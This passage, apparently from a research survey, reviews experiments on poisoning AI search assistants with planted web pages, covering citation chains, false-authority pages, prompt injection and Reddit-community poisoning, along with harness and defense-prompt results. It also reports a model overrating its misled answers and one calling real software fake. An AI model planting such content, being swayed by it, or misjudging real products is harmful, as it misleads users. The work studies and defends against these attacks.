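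Some apparent silent shifts are probably noise. Hidden instructions almost never worked and did not move answers toward the target on average, yet 2.5% of the failed attempts still counted as silent shifts. Two runs of the same model can differ this much by chance, so perhaps 12 of the 15 percentage points for citation chains are a real effect. Other silent shifts may be successful attacks that the yes-or-no judgment missed. The largest silent shift was 0.97, and an answer with a score that high should recommend the target.

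Other evidence suggests that a false claim can partly influence a model's answer. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) tested models on rankings of supplements, beauty products, job postings and rental listings. Most models recognized an invented concept as fake when asked directly, but it still affected their rankings. Asking a model whether a claim is false therefore doesn't reliably show whether the claim changed its answer.

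Models also rated their own misled answers too highly. On consumer technology questions, Chen and colleagues had each model rate the credibility of its answers after successful attacks. These ratings averaged 0.61 out of 1. GPT-5.4 mini, which was not told about the attacks, gave the same answers 0.30.

### Limits of the experiment

SearchGEO always puts the planted pages at the top of the first set of results, so its success rates don't measure how often such pages would reach a model in a real product. The stored results also leave out live changes in ranking. The models ran through developer interfaces without their makers' own search systems, so even the model results may not apply exactly to the consumer apps.

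Every question leads to a recommendation of a product or service, and a model that rejects an unfamiliar supplement may not reject a false news story as readily. Sonnet 4.6 also rejected some genuine software in a separate test by the same researchers, so a low success rate for planted claims can partly reflect a tendency to reject too much.

GPT-5.4 mini, which had the second-best score, also wrote the first drafts of the planted pages and judged the answers. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rejudge a sample of GPT-5.4 mini's answers, and the two judges agreed on all of them. They also had Opus 4.7 write new versions of some planted pages, which changed at most one of GPT-5.4 mini's 308 results. These checks make it unlikely that GPT-5.4 mini's good score comes from favorable judging or from recognizing its own writing, but they don't rule out judging errors for the other 12 models.

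### Other tests rank the models differently

Luo and Chen found nearly the opposite order for two of the same models. When they altered the top three of ten results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the invented brand for 49.8% of products and Gemini 3 Flash for 13.3%. The comparable SearchGEO attacks, which also replaced the top three results, never fooled Sonnet 4.6 and fooled Gemini 3 Flash in 66% to 73% of cases.

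Several differences could explain the reversal. Luo and Chen's models could not search again, whereas Sonnet 4.6 had searched at least twice in 95.5% of its SearchGEO cases. The altered pages were also genuine apart from the brand name, which left few signs of a coordinated campaign for Sonnet to notice. When the researchers replaced the whole text with an invented review, Sonnet 4.6 did better and the other 11 models did worse, which supports this second explanation.

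Language is a less likely cause. The main test was in Chinese, but in a smaller English version, eight of the 12 models had rates within 10 percentage points of their rates in Chinese. The questions also asked for a list, usually of five places or products, which left more room for an unfamiliar name than asking for a single recommendation would.

Bi and colleagues tested newer models on 120 shopping questions. The models searched a fixed collection of 72,039 genuine pages and 770 planted ones. The researchers counted only cases in which the model had seen an invented brand, so their rate measures P(adopted, given in context).

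The same false claim appeared in three forms: as a bare assertion, inside a natural-looking guide or review, and with apparent support such as ratings and certifications. With standard instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended the brand in 29.7%, 38.6% and 51.6% of cases respectively. The averages for all ten models were 43%, 48% and 51%. Apparent support did not make every model more likely to recommend the brand than a bare assertion did. Kimi K3's rates were 37.5%, 32.3% and 35.9%.

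Yang and colleagues also ran a smaller version of their search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Each adopted the plausible false answer about half the time. The next table compares the four tests. Its SearchGEO row covers only the three visible attacks.

| Test | Evidence given to the model | Claude | OpenAI | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | One or three planted pages among ten results | Sonnet 4.6: 0% | GPT-5.4 mini: 0–2% | 3 Flash: 27–73% |
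| Luo and Chen | Three altered pages among ten results | Sonnet 4.6: 50% | GPT-5.4: 21% | 3 Flash: 13% |
| Bi and colleagues | Planted pages in a large fixed collection | Opus 4.8: 30–52% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 33–48% | Not tested |
| Yang and colleagues | Relevant claims altered throughout the results | Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8: about 50% | GPT-5.4 mini: 72% | 3.7 Flash: 41% |

No company's models are the most resistant in every test. The probability that a model adopts a planted claim in its context depends on how the planted page looks, what else is in the context and whether the model can search again. The 0.0% for Sonnet 4.6 would therefore be a bad estimate for a product that gives the model only one set of search results.

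Hagar tested even newer models in October 2026, using five questions about the US midterm elections. Each question came with ten fixed search results, one of which made a false or conspiratorial claim. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna never cited the misleading article. Claude Fable 5.1 cited it in 6% of answers, Opus 5.5 in 24% and Sonnet 5.5 in 26% when they had no stored information about the user.

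These rates measure how often the models cited the misleading article, not how often they adopted its claim. The Claude models also cited far more pages overall, averaging 6.4 to 7.3 of the ten, compared with 2.6 to 3.1 for the GPT models. If the models had picked pages at random, the Claude models would have cited it in roughly 64% to 73% of answers and the GPT models in 26% to 31%. Both groups cited the misleading article considerably less often than that, so both tended to avoid it.

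Even with the search results fixed, the rest of the context can change how a model treats them. Hagar added a short note saying that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. With the note, Opus 5.5 cited the misleading articles in 54% of answers, compared with 24% without it.

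## Telling skepticism apart from prior knowledge and blanket refusal

A model that reads a planted claim may reject it for at least three reasons. It may have judged the source weak, it may have learned the right answer in training, or it may reject anything unfamiliar, whether true or false. These reasons lead to different results on new topics. A model that relies on its training has nothing to check a claim about a new product against, and a model that rejects the unfamiliar will also reject true reports about that product.

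Each explanation needs a different test. Changing only the publisher of a page shows whether a model judges sources. Comparing its responses to false claims about known facts and claims about invented subjects shows whether it relies on memory. Including true claims that the model can't have learned in training helps detect blanket refusal. The table shows how three idealized models would respond.

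| Claim in the context | Judges sources | Relies on memory | Refuses the unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, contradicts a well-known fact, weak publisher | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| False, invented subject, weak publisher | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| The same text, reputable publisher | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| True but unfamiliar, reputable publisher | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

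A test that uses only false claims about well-known facts would give all three models a perfect score. Real models mix these habits, so a tester should expect differences in rates rather than a clear yes or no for each model.

### Known facts and invented facts

Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" for a disagreement between pieces of information available to a model. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists three kinds. In a context-memory conflict, the context contradicts what the model learned in training. In an inter-context conflict, retrieved pages contradict each other. In an intra-memory conflict, the model's own knowledge is inconsistent, so it answers differently when the wording of the question changes. A planted page can cause the first two at once if its subject is familiar, but it causes neither if its subject is invented and no other page covers it.

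Early experiments on conflicts between context and memory seemed to give contradictory results. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped the correct name in a passage for a wrong one, and models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2024) instead used newly written passages that coherently supported the wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. When the models saw evidence on both sides, however, they favored the side that matched their memory. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) attributes the gap between the 47% and 96% results to the quality of the text, because the rest of a passage still fits the original answer after a simple name swap.

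*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) points out that a model can pass a test containing only wrong documents by ignoring every document. It therefore also includes correct documents on questions that the model got wrong by itself. It measures two opposite errors, context bias, which means following a wrong document when the model's own answer was right, and prior bias, which means keeping a wrong answer when the document was right. Across 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news, GPT-4o followed the wrong document in 60.8% of the cases where it had known the answer.

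One of their examples shows how memory can look like skepticism. Asked for the maximum daily dose of a drug, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, though the correct figure was 30 mg. It answered 45 mg when the document gave that figure, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. The source was the same both times, so the model must have rejected 300 mg because the number looked wrong. Across the dataset, models adopted a false value less often the further it was from the truth, and when they had been confident in their own answer.

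Newer models can be just as likely to follow a false statement. Jeripity Venkata put one false sentence in front of each of 450 questions, most of them about films, books and other creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models answered each question on their own before seeing the false sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

In SearchGEO, the same Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended a planted product, but it had genuine search results to compare with the planted pages. Here it had only one sentence, placed in the user's message, and may have taken it as a premise.

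Once a model had committed to an answer, well-known facts were harder to override. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence 84.6% of the time for subjects with few Wikipedia page views and 53.8% for those with many. However, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models resisted contradiction most on facts that change over time or that people dispute, and that these traits predicted resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect of changeability, measured by how often people had edited the subject's database entry, but the director or author of a creative work rarely changes.

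A tester can first ask each question several times without search to learn what the model already knows, and then plant equally plausible false claims about known facts and about invented subjects, using the same kind of page and the same instructions for both. The instructions matter because telling models to use their own knowledge, instead of only the document, lowered adoption in Jeripity Venkata's test from nearly 100% to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model. If a model rejects 90% of the false claims about known facts but only 20% of those about invented subjects, most of its resistance comes from memory, and it will resist few false claims in a data void.

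### The same claim from different publishers

The features that people use to judge a text had little effect on earlier models. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected real web pages that gave opposite answers to contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 Chat, one paragraph for each side and recorded which one the answer agreed with. Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone did not make a model more likely to agree with a paragraph and sometimes made it less likely, while making the paragraph look more relevant to the question helped a lot. The researchers left out web addresses and other publisher information, so their results concern only the text.

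*Whose Facts Win?* comes closest to changing only the publisher. The researchers gave 13 open-weight models two tables about an invented person, place or product that differed in one fact, such as a date of birth. They measured how likely each model was to choose each answer, first with no sources named and then with an invented source above each table. For example, if a model chooses the first table's answer with 50% probability without sources, and 65% when that table is attributed to a government agency and the other to a social media user, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Prior knowledge can't explain the change because the subjects don't exist.

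Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. But when the researchers showed the social media user's table twice, every model switched to that user's version. Repeating the table had an average effect of 30 points, compared with about 6 for putting two users' names above a single copy. The models apparently responded to the repeated text rather than to the number of people who agreed.

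Chen and colleagues found the reverse for Gemini 3 Flash, which was swayed by distinct sources but hardly at all by copies of one page. The two experiments used different models and different tasks. One forced a choice between two answers, and the other asked for a written recommendation. A tester who wants to know how a particular assistant handles repetition has to test that assistant.

Asking a model which sources it trusts is not a good substitute for this kind of experiment. When the researchers asked a model directly which of two sources was more credible, its stated preference was significantly opposed to its behavior in 38 of 195 comparisons.

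In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search many times and then write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, they devised a conclusion and confirmed that it was false. They then generated documents supporting it, varying the apparent publisher and the style, with instructions that the writing be equally good at every level of authority. They tested two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models, and Google's Gemini Deep Research. The table gives the share of reports that endorsed the false conclusion.

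| Planted documents | Open-source agents (average) | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, high-authority publisher | 61.0% | 54% |
| Paper, medium-authority publisher | 57.7% | 46% |
| Paper, low-authority publisher | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog, high-authority publisher | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article, high-authority publisher | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post, high-authority publisher | 37.5% | 28% |

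Without planted documents, none of the open-source agents' reports reached the false conclusion. The publisher's apparent authority strongly affected Gemini Deep Research. It affected the open-source agents much less, and they still endorsed almost half of the false conclusions when the publisher looked obscure.

The publisher effect could partly come from retrieval, because the open-source agents had to find the documents in a search pool. But the gap was even wider when Zhu and colleagues gave the documents directly to Gemini, so retrieval is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The documents also differed across publishers, because a model wrote each one separately and kept only the false conclusion and its figures the same.

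The effect of style is harder to interpret. A social media post is much shorter than a paper and appears to contain less evidence, so a model that discounts posts may be responding to the lack of detail rather than the format. The contrast with Wan and colleagues' results also doesn't prove that models have changed, since adding references to a web page alters it much less than rewriting it as a paper.

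A false page can exploit a model's sensitivity to the publisher by imitating a trusted one, just as it can exploit source weighting in a ranker. Zhu and colleagues made up the institutions in their study, including the prestigious ones, so the models gave extra weight to names with no track record.

The same experiment adds to the evidence that a model may be able to identify a false document and still adopt its claim. Before the test, five models with web search checked every document, and the researchers kept only those that all five classified as false. Three of these models later ran the open-source agents. They had rejected the documents when checking them one at a time, yet they endorsed many of the same conclusions when writing a report. The models may not recognize every false document, because the researchers rewrote or dropped any that a checker believed.

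### Tool results and plain text

Models usually receive web pages as tool results, a type of message separate from the user's text. They might trust a claim more because it arrives in this form. Bronder (2026) tested this on Claude Opus 5 in August 2026 in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* Claude had to name the color code assigned to an item or abstain. The conversation contained a record or a statement that gave a code, and in most trials that code was wrong.

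In the first experiment, Claude gave the false code in 14 of 24 trials when the code came from a tool result and in none of 22 when it came from the assistant's own earlier statement. A repeat four days later gave 7 of 24 and 0 of 24. A third experiment suggests that something other than greater trust in tool results explains the difference. Bronder told Claude in advance that it would see two records, one as a tool result and one as plain text, and placed them together in the final message. Claude adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result contained it and in all 60 when the plain text did.

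The tool-result format was therefore not necessary. In the first two experiments, the user asked Claude to retrieve a record, and only the tool result met that request. In the third, the user introduced both records as material for the task. The outcome may have depended on whether the user had told Claude to consult the text, as is the case with most search results.

One version of the first experiment added a notice marking the tool result as "unchecked", along with other information about the record. Claude accepted 25 of 36 codes without the notice and 18 of 36 with it, a drop that could be chance. The drop was entirely in correct codes, where acceptance fell from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12. Claude accepted 15 of 24 false codes with the notice, about as many as before. Claude had no way to tell from the conversation which records were correct, so the notice could only have affected correct and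 false codes differently by chance, and the combined figures are the safer comparison. At most, the notice made Claude more cautious about every record.

For the same reason, accepting a false code here isn't a sign of gullibility. In a separate run, Bronder gave Claude a tool that returned the correct code. Claude used it in all 144 conversations and answered correctly every time.

### True but unfamiliar claims

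Chen and colleagues also tested whether models reject real skills, which are packages that add an ability to an AI agent, such as managing an inbox or running payroll. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini to recommend skills for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in ten high-stakes situations. Each model answered once with genuine search results and once with three planted pages that agreed on an invented skill. They then tried the planted pages on six situations in each of three skill ecosystems: OpenClaw, Anthropic Skills and Hermes Agent.

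| Search results | Outcome | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Denied OpenClaw or its skills | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Genuine | Gave no useful answer | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| With planted pages, OpenClaw | Accepted the invented skill | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With planted pages, three ecosystems | Accepted the invented skill | 0 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

Claude and GPT-5.4 mini were the two most resistant models in SearchGEO's main test, with almost the same score, but they failed in opposite ways in this one. Claude rejected the invented skills but refused to recommend real ones nearly as often. GPT-5.4 mini answered well from genuine results but gave the install command for almost every invented skill. The larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16 of 18.

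The researchers suggested that GPT-5.4 mini's earlier resistance came from memory. Its reversal fits that suggestion, since it probably had much less training data about skills for recently released agents than about password managers or diabetes treatments. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Claude's behavior was not quite blanket refusal either. When the researchers replaced the risky action with a harmless one in four of the situations, such as summarizing flight prices instead of booking a flight, Claude stopped denying that OpenClaw or its skills were real, although it still gave no useful answer in three of the four. It also made no such denials in 11 checks on Hermes Agent and ordinary developer tools. The denials seem to depend on the stakes and on something specific to OpenClaw, but 11 checks are too few to rule out a false rejection rate as high as 24%.

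Some of this caution is reasonable, since installing the wrong payroll software could do serious damage. But a model can decline to recommend an installation without calling a real product fake, so a test should count the two responses separately. The test should also present real and invented items in the same way. In this experiment, three agreeing pages supported each invented skill, but the genuine results may not have included three pages about any one real skill.

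### Measuring discernment separately from caution

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how willing they are to say yes. Applied here, it assumes that the model gives each claim a credibility score. True claims score higher on average than planted ones, but the two groups overlap. The model accepts every claim that scores above a decision threshold, so raising the threshold makes it accept fewer planted claims and fewer true ones.

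The distance between the two groups' averages is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measured in standard deviations. If both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of true claims that the model accepts and F is the share of planted claims that it accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A model that accepts true and planted claims equally often has a d′ of 0, whatever its threshold.

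Suppose assistant A accepts 90% of true claims and 30% of planted ones, while assistant B accepts 55% and 5%.

A: d′ = 1.28 − (−0.52) ≈ 1.81

B: d′ = 0.13 − (−1.64) ≈ 1.77

B accepts only a sixth as many planted claims, so it would look far better in an ordinary attack test. But the two are almost equally good at telling true claims from planted ones. Their thresholds differ, and the usual measure of this is

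c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A threshold midway between the two averages gives c = 0, and higher values mean more caution. A has a c of −0.38 and B has a c of 0.76. If A raised its threshold until it accepted only 5% of planted claims, it would accept about 56% of true ones and perform almost the same as B. An assistant that accepted 90% of true claims and only 5% of planted ones would have a d′ of 2.93, making it better than A or B at telling true claims from planted ones.

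*ClashEval* provides real rates for this calculation. The next table uses how often each 2024 model followed a correct document after answering incorrectly on its own, and how often it followed a wrong document after answering correctly on its own.

| Model | Followed correct document | Followed wrong document | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 31.3% | 1.77 |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1% | 40.1% | 1.43 |
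| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.0% | 49.0% | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 60.8% | 1.02 |
| Llama 3 | 79.3% | 52.9% | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 62.6% | 0.68 |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct documents equally often, so the difference in their responses to wrong ones reflects better discrimination, not just more caution. Much of that discrimination probably comes from memory, because the wrong documents contradicted answers the model could already give, whereas the correct ones supplied answers it couldn't. To measure how well a model judges sources, a tester would have to calculate d′ from true and planted claims that are equally unfamiliar to the model.

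Small samples make d′ unreliable. With 100 true and 100 planted claims for each assistant, the difference between A's and B's d′ has a margin of error of about 0.64, so only a large gap would be convincing. d′ also has no finite value when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, as most rates in the skill test were. Testers often add half a case to each count to avoid this, but with ten cases this adjustment strongly affects the result.

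Equal discernment doesn't make A and B equally useful. Among 10,000 claims of which 1% are planted, B would accept 25 fewer planted claims than A but reject 3,465 more true ones. B would be better only if accepting a planted claim did at least 139 times as much harm as rejecting a true one. If half the claims were planted, that threshold would fall to 1.4 times.

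## How instructions and the search loop change the result

The harness, meaning the model's instructions and search loop, is part of the search pipeline, but it works by changing what the model does. A developer can reduce how often a model adopts false claims by telling it to confirm claims with a second source, or by making it search five times instead of once. Neither requires retraining the model or changing the search ranking. A test with fixed search results therefore measures the model and its harness together. To separate their effects, a tester has to run the same model in several harnesses.

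Developers decide what instructions to give the assistant about source quality, how many searches it runs, how many results it receives, how much text it gets from each page, and whether a separate step checks the evidence or the answer. Dong and colleagues tested most of these choices in SafeSearch, mainly in September 2025.

### How SafeSearch works

SafeSearch has 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful advice, prompt injection and misinformation. For each case, OpenAI's o4-mini generated a question an ordinary user might ask, a bad outcome, and a kind of web page that could cause it. It also generated guidelines for the page and a checklist for judging the answer. One question is what evidence links a new migraine medicine to liver damage.

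The researchers kept a case only if the page misled a small model, Qwen3-8B, and the model answered safely without it. About 7% of the draft cases for prompt injection and harmful advice passed, compared with 31% for advertising. This selection makes the success rates higher than they would be for an average bad page.

In each test, the software added one planted page to the first search only, after five genuine Google results. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the page and judged the answers. On a sample of 200 answers, it agreed with one human reviewer 96% of the time and with the other 98%. Without the planted page, it marked only 0.81% of answers as unsafe, so the page caused nearly all the failures.

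The simplest harness, a fixed workflow, searches once for the user's exact words. The tool-calling harness lets the model write its own queries and search up to three times. The deep-research harness splits the question into parts, searches for each, and decides whether to continue, for up to three rounds of two searches. Dong and colleagues tested 17 models, five of them in all three harnesses. The table gives their attack success rates.

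| Model | Fixed workflow | Tool calling | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1% | 65.8% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.1% |

The models rank in the same order in every column. Across 15 of the models, the rankings in the fixed workflow and in tool calling have a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means identical rankings. Kimi K2 moved the most, from fifth most vulnerable to eleventh. A test in one harness can therefore give a fair idea of which models are more resistant, but not of how often they will fail in another. GPT-5 mini also did worse with deep research than with tool calling, so the safest harness for one model may not be the safest for another.

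Deep research protected GPT-4.1 mini much more against prompt injection than against misinformation. The success rate of prompt injection fell from 88.9% in the fixed workflow to 9.4% with deep research, while that of misinformation fell only from 96.7% to 77.2%. Prompt injection makes up a fifth of the cases but accounts for almost half of the overall improvement, so the overall figures overstate how much deep research reduces the adoption of false claims.

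### How much of the gain is just more searching

Deep research may do better because of how it organizes the work, or only because it searches more. Dong and colleagues compared the two harnesses at equal search limits, using GPT-4.1 mini. In one version the model could stop early, and in the other it had to use every search it was allowed.

| Harness | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
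| Tool calling, may stop early | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Tool calling, must use all | 49.9% | 43.7% | 36.7% |
| Deep research, may stop early | 63.2% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| Deep research, must use all | 59.4% | 56.4% | 46.2% |

Raising the tool-call limit made no difference when the model could stop early, because it often did. Requiring it to use all three searches lowered the success rate by 25 percentage points. Deep research's advantage came largely from using more of its search budget. With a limit of six searches, it was 16 points better when both harnesses could stop early, but 13 points worse when both had to use all six.

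The test's design probably makes extra searching look more useful than it is. Only the first search returns the planted page, so each later search adds only genuine results. The planted page is one of six pages after one search, and one of 46 after nine if no page appears twice. On the open web, a planted page could turn up in several searches. When the researchers moved the planted page to the third of three compulsory searches, it succeeded more often than when it was in the first.

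Zhu and colleagues found that timing mattered much more in their deep-research experiment. Agents endorsed the false conclusion in their reports in 40.5% of cases when they received the planted document before starting research, 44.2% when they received it during research, and 85.5% when they received it just before writing the report. WebThinker endorsed false conclusions less often than DeerFlow when the document came early (27.7% against 53.3%), but slightly more often when it came last (87.7% against 83.3%). WebThinker's early advantage therefore seems to come from later research displacing the false evidence rather than from better judgment when writing the report.

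Extra searching can also help a model resist false claims without making it better at spotting bad evidence. Bi and colleagues gave Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B either one search with the full text of the top pages, or a loop in which they could search and open pages repeatedly. Both models recommended invented brands less often with the loop, even on questions where they had seen a planted page in both setups. But they were hardly better at recognizing the planted evidence as unreliable, and their answers were mostly no more useful.

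### Whether model rankings always hold

The stable order of models in SafeSearch may not hold for every set of models and harnesses. Zhu and colleagues tested three models in both DeerFlow and WebThinker. Intern-S1-Pro endorsed the most false conclusions in DeerFlow (76%), but DeepSeek V4 Pro endorsed the most in WebThinker (60%). Switching from DeerFlow to WebThinker lowered Intern-S1-Pro's rate by 21 percentage points and DeepSeek V4 Pro's by only 5.

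Harnesses also matter in general tests of AI agents. *Mingbird* (2026) cites one study in which changing the harness moved a model's score by up to 28 points, and another, covering 66 configurations, in which model rankings reversed. Neither study tested planted content. In SafeSearch, success rates with tool calling range from 5% to 78% across models. A change of harness is less likely to reverse gaps that large than the small ones between Zhu and colleagues' three models.

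### Instructions about source quality

Companies publish only general rules about reliable sources, so researchers write and test their own instructions. Dong and colleagues added a reminder that some websites might be unreliable, but it had little effect. In SearchGEO, Chen and colleagues used a more detailed prompt based on guidance from OWASP, a software security organization. The prompt ranks evidence in five levels, requires two or three independent sources for a claim, and tells the model to treat all web content as potentially hostile.

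They tested this prompt on three models and also ran the models in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with nearly standard settings. The table gives the success rate across all six attacks.

| Model | Basic harness | With defense prompt | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

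The prompt reduced failures in all three models, by about two thirds for MiniMax M2.7 but only about a fifth for Gemini 3 Flash. Citation chains fooled Gemini in 68.2% of cases with the prompt and 65.9% without it. A model may treat the three linked pages as meeting the requirement for several sources if it doesn't check whether they are independent.

Bi and colleagues tested a cautionary prompt on ten newer models. On average, it lowered the rate at which the models recommended an invented brand by 12 to 15 percentage points. With the prompt, the rate was 29% for bare assertions, 36% for natural-looking guides and 39% for pages with apparent support. The benefit again depended on the model. For bare assertions, Kimi K3's rate fell from 37.5% to 10.9%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed at 33.3%.

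With the cautionary prompt, the models found and opened new independent evidence about the brand in 17% of cases, up from 2%. In 23 of these cases, the model had already accepted the brand before it checked, and in 17 of those 23 it then reversed that judgment. Checking seems to work fairly well when it happens, but 23 cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

The prompt also increased token use by an average of 24.5%, and by 52% for Claude Opus 4.8. It made every model's answers less useful, by between 0.01 and 0.27 points on a scale from 0 to 2.

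Instructions may not fully overcome a model's tendency to favor repeated claims. In *Whose Facts Win?*, telling models to consider source credibility made them less likely to favor a repeated claim. But among the Llama models, only the largest then consistently preferred the more credible sources.

### The same harness can help one model and hurt another

OpenClaw lowered the overall attack success rate for DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M2.7. For Gemini 3 Flash, successful attacks rose from 83 to 90 out of 264, which could be chance. But the false-authority attack's success rate on Gemini rose from 27.3% to 59.1%, and those 14 additional successes in 44 cases are unlikely to be chance. The same attack became less successful on the other two models. Chen and colleagues did not test which part of OpenClaw caused the difference, and its instructions, tools and added skills could all have contributed.

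The researchers had to change OpenClaw before making the comparison. They started a new session for each case because OpenClaw otherwise carried earlier questions and answers into later ones. Instructions meant for group chats had also caused DeepSeek V4 Flash to stay silent on 60% of the questions, so they added a message to prevent this.

Their third change was to require a search. Without that requirement, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 29% of cases and MiniMax M2.7 in 0.3%. If Gemini adopted the planted claim in 34.1% of the cases where it searched and in none of the others, its measured rate would be 0.29 × 0.341, or about 10%. It would look three times as resistant, although its response to planted pages had not changed. MiniMax's rate would be close to zero.

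### How much text and how many results to show

Short extracts help a model decide what to read. When *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) removed 25-token extracts, chosen to match the query, from a search agent's results, the agent's accuracy fell by 2.9 to 6.8 points and it needed more model calls. Removing extracts to protect a model from planted claims could therefore make its answers to ordinary questions less accurate.

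Dong and colleagues varied the maximum length per page for Qwen3-8B in the fixed workflow. As the limit increased, the attack success rate first rose, probably because a low limit had cut off part of the planted page. It then fell as more text from the genuine pages entered the context.

They also found that planted pages succeeded more often when the search returned fewer results. This agrees with the idea that genuine text dilutes the false claim, although the earlier experiments on planted passages found little benefit from longer result lists. Dilution also has limits in deep research. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) simulated an attack on an entire Reddit community. The agents cited the planted content at rates of 30% to 53%, though it made up only 0.5% to 4% of what they retrieved. Excluding all user-generated content stopped the attack but made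 the reports worse.

### Adding a separate check

Dong and colleagues added a separate check in which GPT-4.1 mini removed search results it judged unreliable before the answering model read them. The check caught 44.2% of the planted pages and roughly halved the attack success rate. The chain formula predicts about this much reduction if the filter lowers P(kept in context, given retrieved) and the answering model treats the remaining pages as before. This is further evidence that a model can identify bad pages and still be misled by them when it answers.

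Zhu and colleagues tested two defenses in DeerFlow. One was a prompt telling the agent to verify evidence as it worked. The other was a second agent, running the same model, that verified the finished report claim by claim. Without either defense, the three models endorsed 60% to 76% of the false conclusions. The prompt lowered this to between 37% and 57%, and the second agent lowered it to between 20% and 58%.

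Combining the prompt with the second agent worked best for two models, with a lowest rate of 15%. But for Intern-S1-Pro, the rate was 62% with both, 57% with the prompt alone and 58% with the second agent alone. The second agent searched the same collection, including the planted documents, so it could find the false evidence again and treat it as confirmation. Checking against different sources might work better, but this experiment did not include such a check.

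Asking a model to rate a claim's credibility can make it less likely to act on the claim, even when the question is meant only as a measurement. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), researchers asked models to rate the credibility of false notices before deciding whether to act on them. When they removed the rating question, four of the models carried out more harmful actions. A tester who asks a model whether it believes a page before asking for a recommendation in the same conversation may therefore overestimate the model's resistance.

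### What more searching costs

More searching can make a model less likely to decline questions that have no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues tested this in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as how many eggs tigers lay. Across nine models, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. But the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined to answer directly fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

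When the researchers raised o4-mini's limit from 0 to 19 searches, its accuracy on answerable questions peaked at about seven and then leveled off, while it declined fewer and fewer of the unanswerable ones. They measured the cost of each response as

cost = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches

and divided the total cost by the number of correct responses, counting a justified refusal as correct. A response with 400 tokens written, 8,000 read and three searches costs 400 + 2,000 + 1,500 = 3,900. If half of such responses are correct, the cost per correct response is 7,800. For o4-mini, this figure rose steadily with the search limit.

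Poor search results made the problem worse. When a noisy collection of web pages replaced a current copy of Wikipedia, the models searched more and the average cost per correct response rose by a factor of 3.6, while accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%.

The content of the results mattered even more for unanswerable questions. Models declined to answer in 89% to 99% of cases when all the relevant evidence suggested that a question had no answer, but in only 16% to 20% when it all seemed to support one. A data void with a planted page resembles the second situation, so extra searches may help little there, although they helped in SafeSearch by finding genuine pages.

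Instructions can recover some of the lost caution. Telling six models that declining was acceptable raised the rate of justified refusals from 50.2% to 60.2% and cut the cost per correct response by 24%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points.

### What to hold constant and what to log

In a fair comparison, the tester runs every model in every harness with the same questions, planted pages and stored search results, then changes one setting at a time, as Hagar did by adding a single sentence of stored information about the user. Each test should begin in a new conversation, because even harmless earlier questions can affect the result. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini declined fewer unanswerable questions after a series of answerable ones.

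The search limit, the number of results, the amount of text per page and the exact instructions should stay the same unless the test is about one of them. The planted page's position and the search in which it first appears should also stay the same. The tester has to log how many searches each model made, because two models with the same limit may make very different numbers of searches.

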